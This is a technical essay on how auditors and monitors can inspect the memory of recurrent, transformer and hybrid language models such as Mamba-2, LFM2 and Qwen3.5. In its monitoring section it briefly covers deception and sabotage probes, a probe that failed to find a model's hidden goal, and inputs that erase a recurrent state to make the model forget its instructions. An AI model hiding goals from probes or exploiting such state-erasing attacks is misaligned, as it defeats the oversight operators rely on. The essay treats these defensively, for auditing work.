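All of this matters less if the operator kept the text. In the definition by Jelassi and colleagues, a state depends only on the starting state and the tokens since then, so an auditor with the model, the input and the output can regenerate every state by feeding in the same tokens again. The auditor can regenerate a transformer's cache the same way. Random sampling doesn't prevent this, because the recorded output contains the tokens the model sampled.

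A rerun gives the auditor every write, query and residual vector, including those that neither a snapshot nor a cache would contain. This is the strongest argument against treating either memory as the main evidence. The driving team obtained its traces of neural activity through reruns. If the operator keeps good records, an auditor can reconstruct a run equally well with either architecture.

This fails most obviously when the text no longer exists. Operators may delete conversations to protect their users or to comply with the law. Keeping the cache instead doesn't solve the problem, because anyone with the model may be able to recover the text from it. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored hidden vectors should have the same legal protection as the prompts themselves. A state snapshot probably reveals less of the exact wording, but no one has shown that it is safe to keep.

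Reruns can also fail when a model carries its state from one session to the next. Suppose an assistant saves its state on Monday night and reloads it on Tuesday morning. The text of Tuesday's conversation then isn't enough to reproduce Tuesday's states. The auditor also needs either every earlier conversation or a snapshot from the start of Tuesday's session. An 84-megabyte snapshot can replace months of text. Transformers have a similar problem if an operator reuses a saved cache without recording the text that produced it.

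The third difficulty is that reruns may be inexact. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order may depend on the hardware or on how many users the system is serving at once. Feeding in the recorded output prevents these differences from changing the words of the conversation. But if two possible words had nearly equal scores, the auditor may be unable to tell which one scored higher in the original run. The problem is bigger if the operator has updated or compressed the model since the conversation, because the auditor is then rerunning a different model.

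A rerun from text would also miss any change someone made directly to the state, such as the steering edits in earlier experiments. Occasional snapshots would help, because if a rerun produces a state that differs from the saved one by more than rounding can explain, the auditor knows something is wrong with the text, the model or the state.

### What to log

An operator could preserve the full history of a recurrent state by saving a snapshot after every token, but saving only what each update needs would take less storage. For each layer of Mamba-2 with default settings, an update needs 5,120 inputs to the recurrence, 128 numbers that determine where they go in the state, and 80 decay factors. Across 64 layers, that is 340,992 numbers per token, about 1/123 as many as in a snapshot. An auditor could then start from any known state and recompute later states by applying the saved updates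 in order.

The table compares these options for a text of 2,000 tokens, with 16 bits per number:

| Record | Numbers per token | Total size |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1 | 4 kilobytes |
| Mamba-2, final snapshot only | none | 84 megabytes |
| Pythia, complete cache | 163,840 | 655 megabytes |
| Mamba-2, all writes | 340,992 | 1.4 gigabytes |
| Mamba-2, a snapshot after every token | 41,943,040 | 168 gigabytes |

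A log of Mamba-2's writes takes about twice as much space as Pythia's cache and, like the cache, grows with the length of the text. The recurrent model's memory is small on long texts only because the model discards its history, so an auditor who wants that history has to store the log as well. A transformer already keeps much of this record in the cache it needs to run.

Logging writes would save less storage in the first version of Mamba. Each channel has its own step size, so a log needs 10,256 numbers per layer and token, about an eighth as many as a snapshot. In Qwen3.5, a write depends on what the state already contains, so the operator would have to log the corrected value that the layer wrote, not just the original one.

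For most audits, it would make more sense to keep the text, the exact version of the model and a snapshot every few thousand tokens. One snapshot per 2,000 tokens would add about 42 kilobytes of storage per token. The auditor could then rerun any part of a long conversation from the nearest earlier snapshot instead of from the beginning, and check the result against the next snapshot.

### Monitoring a running model

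A monitor works while the model is running, so it doesn't have to reconstruct anything. With a fixed-size state, its input never grows but is large from the start. A simple probe needs about 42 million weights to read Mamba-2's whole state, 655,360 to read a single layer's state, and only 2,560 to read the residual stream.

Monitors for transformers can also have a fixed-size input. *AERIC* (2026) describes one that checks for harmful dialogue as a model writes its reply. At each token, it reads the model's current hidden vector and a summary of the prompt, which the system computes once and stores. It can also use its own earlier scores, but it never runs the model again or searches the whole cache. An operator can therefore monitor a model with a constant amount of computation per token without switching to a recurrent model.

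A transformer adds the option of going back to particular tokens. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) tested probes that use the prompt to predict whether the model is about to make something up. Probes that learned which tokens to concentrate on beat simple linear probes by up to 23.1 points, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100. But they were no better than an average of all the tokens at predicting the model's uncertainty.

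A monitor for a recurrent model can't select old tokens from a single state, but it can examine each token as it arrives and keep a running score. Some monitors for transformers already do this. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception, lists probes that read text in windows or update their scores as it streams in. Such monitoring is like the easier of the two lookup tests, where the model was told in advance what to look for. A fixed state is therefore less of a handicap for a monitor with a definite target, such as a known type of attack, than for an auditor with a new question.

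A probe can fail even with the right data. *Telling FIBS* also mentions an earlier study in which probes failed to detect a model's hidden goal, and notes that models may represent different kinds of deception differently.

Auditors of recurrent models also have to watch for inputs that erase the model's state. Later text can't alter the keys and values a transformer has already stored, but in Mamba, a token that produces a large enough step size can erase most of a layer's old state. A malicious input might therefore make the model forget its instructions. *CLASP* (2026) proposes a defence for hybrid models against inputs that corrupt their recurrent state, and describes such weaknesses as absent from pure transformers. *SpectralGuard* (2026) proposes a detector for attacks that make a state-space model's memory collapse. A monitor that checked only occasional snapshots could miss the attack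 and find a state that seemed normal but no longer contained the instructions.

No published study appears to have trained the same kind of probe on a recurrent state and on the activations of a comparable transformer. In the closest comparison, by Paulo and colleagues, the transformer did slightly better at detecting unusual prompts, but the study used both models' residual streams rather than the recurrent state. A fair test would give both probes the same text, number of training examples and amount of compute, then count the attacks each caught and the false alarms each raised. It would also need long conversations, where a state of constant size should help most but has also had the most time to lose information.

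## Liquid AI's language models and other hybrids that keep attention

Liquid AI's language models use a key-value cache to remember a long text, as transformers do, rather than relying on a compressed recurrent state. The company once presented this cache as a weakness of other models. SD Times' *MIT startup Liquid AI releases its first series of generative AI models* (2024) quotes Liquid AI as saying that the cache in transformers "grows linearly with sequence length", while its own models compress their inputs. In July 2025, a Liquid AI press release introduced the second generation, LFM2, as unlike "traditional transformer-based models".

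Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes LFM2-1.2B, a hybrid model with 1.2 billion parameters and 16 blocks. Ten of the blocks use gated short convolutions, and six use grouped-query attention, a common form of attention with a smaller cache. Each block also contains a feedforward network, which keeps no state between tokens.

### The gated short convolution

A convolution block turns each token's vector h into an output o in four steps:

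(B, C, h̃) = Linear(h)

y = B ⊙ h̃

z = Conv(y)

o = Linear_out(C ⊙ z)

The first step produces three vectors from h, each with 2,048 numbers. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, so B controls how much of h̃ enters the convolution, and C controls how much of the result leaves it. The convolution itself is a weighted sum over the current token and the two before it:

z_t = w_0 y_t + w_1 y_(t-1) + w_2 y_(t-2)

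Each of the 2,048 entries has its own three weights, which stay fixed after training. B and C do roughly what they do in Mamba, but there is no A, because no old state carries over.

Suppose the convolution's weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, starting from the newest value, and the values of y so far are 4, 0 and 2. The convolution gives 3, as does the earlier one-number recurrence with A = 0.5. If the next value is 0, the recurrence gives 1.5, of which 0.5 still comes from the 4. The convolution gives 1, because it covers only the last three values, which no longer include the 4.

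To process the next token, the convolution block needs only the last two values of y. It discards older values entirely but stores these two as separate numbers. After the sequence 4, 0, 2, an auditor would find 0 and 2, and after 0, 0, 3, they would find 0 and 3. The recurrence ends at 3 in both cases, so an auditor couldn't tell the two sequences apart from its final state.

Each convolution can move information forward by at most two tokens, so the ten convolution blocks together can move it at most 20. Information from further back can influence the output only through at least one of the six attention blocks.

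### Where LFM2 keeps its memory

Each attention block in LFM2-1.2B has 32 query heads and eight sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. Each key and each value has 64 numbers. For every token, a block stores 2 × 8 × 64 = 1,024 numbers, and the six attention blocks together store 6,144. The ten convolution blocks together store 10 × 2 × 2,048 = 40,960 numbers, however long the text is.

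The same calculation applies to the rest of the family. The largest member, LFM2-8B-A1B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its feedforward networks for each token. Liquid AI's model card, *LFM2 8B A1B*, lists 18 convolution blocks and six attention blocks.

| Model | Convolution blocks | Attention blocks | Numbers stored by the convolutions | Numbers in the cache per token | Numbers in the cache at 32,768 tokens |
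|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-350M | 10 | 6 | 20,480 | 6,144 | 201 million |
| LFM2-700M | 10 | 6 | 30,720 | 6,144 | 201 million |
| LFM2-1.2B | 10 | 6 | 40,960 | 6,144 | 201 million |
| LFM2-2.6B | 22 | 8 | 90,112 | 8,192 | 268 million |
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 18 | 6 | 73,728 | 6,144 | 201 million |

In LFM2-1.2B, the attention cache becomes larger than the convolutions' memory at the seventh token. At 32,768 tokens, the longest text the model accepts, the cache is about 4,900 times larger. At 16 bits per number, the cache then takes up 403 megabytes and the convolutions' memory 82 kilobytes.

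The argument about fixed-size states therefore hardly applies to LFM2. Its fixed-size memory covers two tokens, so it could reflect an instruction from 5,000 tokens ago only if an attention block had just retrieved it. A smaller model also doesn't give an auditor less memory to inspect, since the 350-million-parameter and 8.3-billion-parameter versions have equally large caches.

LFM2-1.2B's cache grows with the text but is still compact. Pythia-2.8B stores about 27 times as many numbers per token. LFM2-1.2B's cache also stays smaller than Mamba-2 2.7B's fixed state until the text reaches about 6,800 tokens, so it can be the smaller of the two for most conversations.

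### Why the company left out recurrent layers

Liquid AI found this design through an automated search. Its engineers trained candidate models and scored each on more than 50 internal quality tests. They also measured speed and peak memory on a Samsung phone and an AMD laptop processor, and discarded candidates that were too slow or needed too much memory. They did not list interpretability among the search's objectives.

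The search could have chosen a recurrent state, since its options included linear attention, Mamba, Mamba-2 and CfC, the continuous-time design from Hasani's group that did poorly in the comparison of robot controllers. The engineers also included versions of such layers that kept only the short convolution, which let them see which part of a layer was responsible for a gain.

At every model size, the search selected short convolutions with a few attention blocks. Adding state-space or linear-attention layers within the same speed and memory limits did not improve average quality and usually made the models slower or increased their memory use.

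Liquid AI argues that recurrent layers in recent hybrids usually already contain a short convolution, which provides most of the remaining benefit once a few attention blocks handle long-range retrieval. In its view, the recurrence then adds too little to justify including it. This is plausible, because Arora and colleagues found that Mamba couldn't learn their standard recall task without its convolution.

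The finding covers small models that serve one user at a time on a phone or laptop, with texts of up to 32,768 tokens. It is based on the company's internal tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat. It doesn't show that recurrent states are useless in larger models, and Alibaba and NVIDIA still use them. But the candidates included the liquid networks behind the original claim about interpretability, and the product doesn't use them.

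### LFM2.5 and LFM3

Liquid AI's model card for the next version, *LFM2.5 1.2B Base*, again lists 10 convolution blocks, six attention blocks and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026), published on 27 October, describes a larger change. LFM3-1.7B has 24 layers, of which 13 are gated short convolutions, five use sliding-window attention and six use global attention. The sliding-window layers attend only to the latest 256 tokens. The global layers attend to the whole text, which can now be up to 256,000 tokens long. Each convolution covers seven tokens instead of three.

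The company tried replacing some convolutions with other kinds of layers and reports that sliding-window attention best balanced quality and speed. Attention of either kind now makes up 11 of 24 layers, compared with six of 16 in LFM2-1.2B.

A sliding-window layer stores an exact key and value for each recent token and drops the oldest when a new one arrives, so its state is fixed in size but not compressed. Together, the 13 convolutions can carry information forward by at most 78 tokens, and the five sliding-window layers by about 1,275. Information from more than about 1,350 tokens back therefore has to come through one of the six global layers. At full context length, each global layer stores keys and values for about 1,000 times as many tokens as a sliding-window layer.

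LFM3 also multiplies each attention head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, which can switch the head off. An auditor who finds a large attention weight on an earlier instruction has to check the gate before concluding that the instruction had any effect.

A complete cache doesn't guarantee that the model can find what is in it. On the 128,000-token version of RULER, a set of tests that includes finding information in long texts, Liquid AI reports a score of 65.6 for LFM3-1.7B and 84.6 for Qwen3.5-4B, which has more than twice as many parameters. If LFM3 ignores an early instruction, an auditor may still be able to recover it from the cache. An instruction that has faded from a recurrent state may be unavailable to both the model and the auditor.

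### Hybrids with a real recurrent state

Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3.5 combine a compressed state with attention. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and six full attention layers. Nemotron 3.5 has 52 layers, 23 of them with a Mamba-2 state. According to Kahawatungu's news article *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning*, the rest are mixture-of-experts layers, which hold no memory of earlier tokens, and some attention layers.

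Other hybrids use different proportions. According to *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), Granite-4.0-H 1B, a model from IBM, has nine Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. RecurrentGemma 2B, from Google, has two recurrent layers for every attention layer, and its attention reaches back only 2,048 tokens. The next table shows where each model keeps its memory, leaving out the short convolutions inside the recurrent layers:

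| Model | Layers with a compressed state | Layers that keep only recent tokens | Layers with a full key-value cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-1.2B | none | 10 convolution | 6 |
| LFM3-1.7B | none | 13 convolution, 5 sliding-window | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 18 | none | 6 |
| Granite-4.0-H 1B | 9 in every 10 | none | 1 in every 10 |
| RecurrentGemma 2B | 2 in every 3 | 1 in every 3 | none |

An auditor can't assume that two hybrids store information in the same place. Qwen3.5's cache keeps a separate entry for a fact from 100,000 tokens ago. In RecurrentGemma, that fact is far beyond the reach of the attention windows, so if the model still has it, the recurrent state must have carried it across most of that distance.

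Some hybrids have both kinds of memory in the same layer. *Component Ablation* also covers a Falcon model with 36 blocks, each of which runs a Mamba-2 path and an attention path side by side. Disabling a whole block would remove both paths, so an auditor has to disable each one separately.

### Finding the heads that retrieve

Researchers can find which parts of a model perform retrieval by switching parts off and measuring what the model can no longer do. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) began with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. To answer a question, a model has to use its knowledge to pick the right option and also retrieve that option's letter from the prompt.

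Researchers removed layers from the end of the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, stopping just before its score collapsed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The shortened model still scored 66%. When they switched off one particular attention head in either of its last two layers, the score fell to about 25%, the same as guessing. Its score on tests that mainly require knowledge stayed at 39%, so the model had kept its knowledge but lost the ability to retrieve the letter of the correct answer.

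The two heads work in sequence. The first, which Bick and colleagues call a gather head, collects the contents of each option into the vector of the line break that ends it. At the final token, the second, an aggregate head, puts most of its attention weight on the line break after the correct option and extracts the letter. An auditor who looked only at the final token's attention would see it concentrated on a line break and might dismiss that as noise.

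Bick and colleagues then blocked every connection that is not part of this explanation. The gather heads could read only within a single option, and the aggregate heads could read only the line breaks. The shortened models scored the same on MMLU as the originals. The result held for Llama and for two purely recurrent models, Falcon-Mamba-7B and the Mamba-2 model Llamba-8B, which makes it much stronger evidence for the explanation than a plausible attention map.

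The result seems to contradict Arora and colleagues, who found that transformers and Mamba solve associative recall differently. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's very small models and artificial tasks. Even so, the recurrent models used the mechanism less cleanly. Their aggregate heads spread weight over neighbouring tokens, and the models needed more of these heads. Llama reached 98% of its MMLU score with one aggregate head, Llamba reached 95% with two, and Falcon-Mamba reached 86% with four.

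Zamba2-7B is a hybrid with six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer, but its attention layers do most of the aggregating. Bick and colleagues disabled nine attention heads at the final token and left every Mamba-2 layer intact. The model's MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while its accuracy on the knowledge tests stayed at 70%.

They also ran the experiment in reverse. They trained a version of Llamba one layer at a time, each layer separately imitating the matching layer of Llama, and it scored only 33% on MMLU. Restoring Llama's original layer 17 raised the score to 50%, and restoring a single attention head from that layer raised it to 44%. Restoring most other layers made little difference or lowered the score.

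Michalak and Abreu (2025) found an even sharper division in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*. When they disabled attention in two sizes of RecurrentGemma and in Jamba-Mini-1.6, another hybrid, retrieval accuracy fell to zero, and better prompts didn't help. When they kept only 15% of the attention heads, retrieval remained nearly perfect, and the models kept 84% of their MMLU performance.

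### What the recurrent layers contribute to a lookup

Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention. Their result shows that retrieval needs attention, but not that the recurrent layers contribute nothing. If an attention layer's query is wrong, the lookup fails even if the rest of the layer works correctly.

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that the recurrent layers help construct this query, which determines what attention looks up. This was true of both Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 layers, and in larger models the computation of the query was spread across several blocks. An auditor who traced an answer back to an attention head would know where the model got the fact, but would still have to examine the recurrent layers to learn why the model retrieved that fact.

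The recurrent layers also affect what an auditor can find in a hybrid's attention cache. *Retrievit* (2026) compared transformers, state-space models and hybrids on artificial retrieval tasks. Hybrids were best at finding a short sequence in a text, but transformers were better at retrieving items by position. The paper attributes this to state-space layers, which give tokens vectors that reflect which other tokens are nearby. So the keys and values in a hybrid's cache can already contain information that a recurrent layer added.

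In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) trained small hybrids with different mixtures of attention and recurrence. They also describe the two as working together rather than having fully separate roles. A minority of attention heads, which receive no direct information about token positions, often find the relevant tokens but gather information coarsely. The other heads, including the recurrent ones, focus more narrowly and reduce the noise.

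### Several memories and several tools

An examiner auditing a hybrid like Qwen3.5 or Nemotron needs a different method for each of its two kinds of memory. For the key-value cache, they can trace attention weights to individual entries or try to recover the text from it. The recurrent state has no such entries, so they need a lens like Wang and Reid's or a dictionary of writes like Young's.

Information can also move from one store to the other. Suppose a user asks at the start of a conversation for all distances in kilometres. The following could happen:

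1. At token 50, the attention layers store keys and values for "kilometres" in the cache.
2. At token 5,000, an attention layer retrieves the instruction and adds it to the residual stream.
3. The next recurrent layer writes it into the state.
4. At token 5,100, the model converts a distance using what is in the state, without attending to token 50.

An auditor who checked the attention weights at token 5,100 would find no sign of the instruction, and reading the state wouldn't show them where "kilometres" came from. To reconstruct what happened, they would have to follow the information through both memories, token by token.

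If the cache and the state both hold the instruction, erasing either one alone may change nothing, and an auditor could also wrongly conclude that neither matters. The auditor would need to erase each store separately and then both together. Afendulev and colleagues found little duplication in their two hybrids, but this may not hold for instructions they didn't test.

*Shifting Mechanisms* sorts models' answers on retrieval tasks by three known mechanisms that could have produced them. Nearly half of the predictions from RecurrentGemma 2B and Granite-4.0-H 1B fitted none of the three. The paper leaves open whether these models use some other mechanism or are simply too small.

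A map of the retrieval layers may also go out of date. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) studies hybrids that lose long-range recall after fine-tuning on chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that models write before an answer. To find the layers that matter for recall in ordinary transformers, it sets a layer's query and key weights to zero, which gives every token the same score, so the layer can only average the values. It then measures how far retrieval accuracy falls. An auditor should repeat a test like this on the fine-tuned model that a company sells.

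### Whether a few attention layers make tracing easier

Hybrids may still be easier to trace in one respect, because an auditor has fewer places to check if only a few layers can reach distant text. LFM2-1.2B has 192 attention heads, compared with 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B, and text more than 20 tokens back can affect its output only through those heads. The weights are public, so an auditor could disable each head in turn on a set of retrieval questions, then test whether the important ones explain a particular answer. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) uses the same kind of test to design hybrids, on the grounds that retrieval depends on a small set of heads.

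This is a good argument for hybrids, but it doesn't support the claim about compressed states. The lookup is traceable because attention keeps a separate entry for every token. Retrieval was also concentrated in a few heads in Llama, a pure transformer, so a hybrid mainly shortens the search for them. In Qwen3.5, even a perfect map of the attention heads would miss an instruction that reached the output through the recurrent state. LFM2 has no such state, which may make it easier to trace than Qwen3.5.

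The six attention blocks can still relay information through several intermediate tokens, so the information behind a single answer may have many possible routes. Finding the right route would show an auditor which earlier text the model used. The auditor would still have to interpret a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions, where features overlap as in other language models, to explain what the model did with that text.
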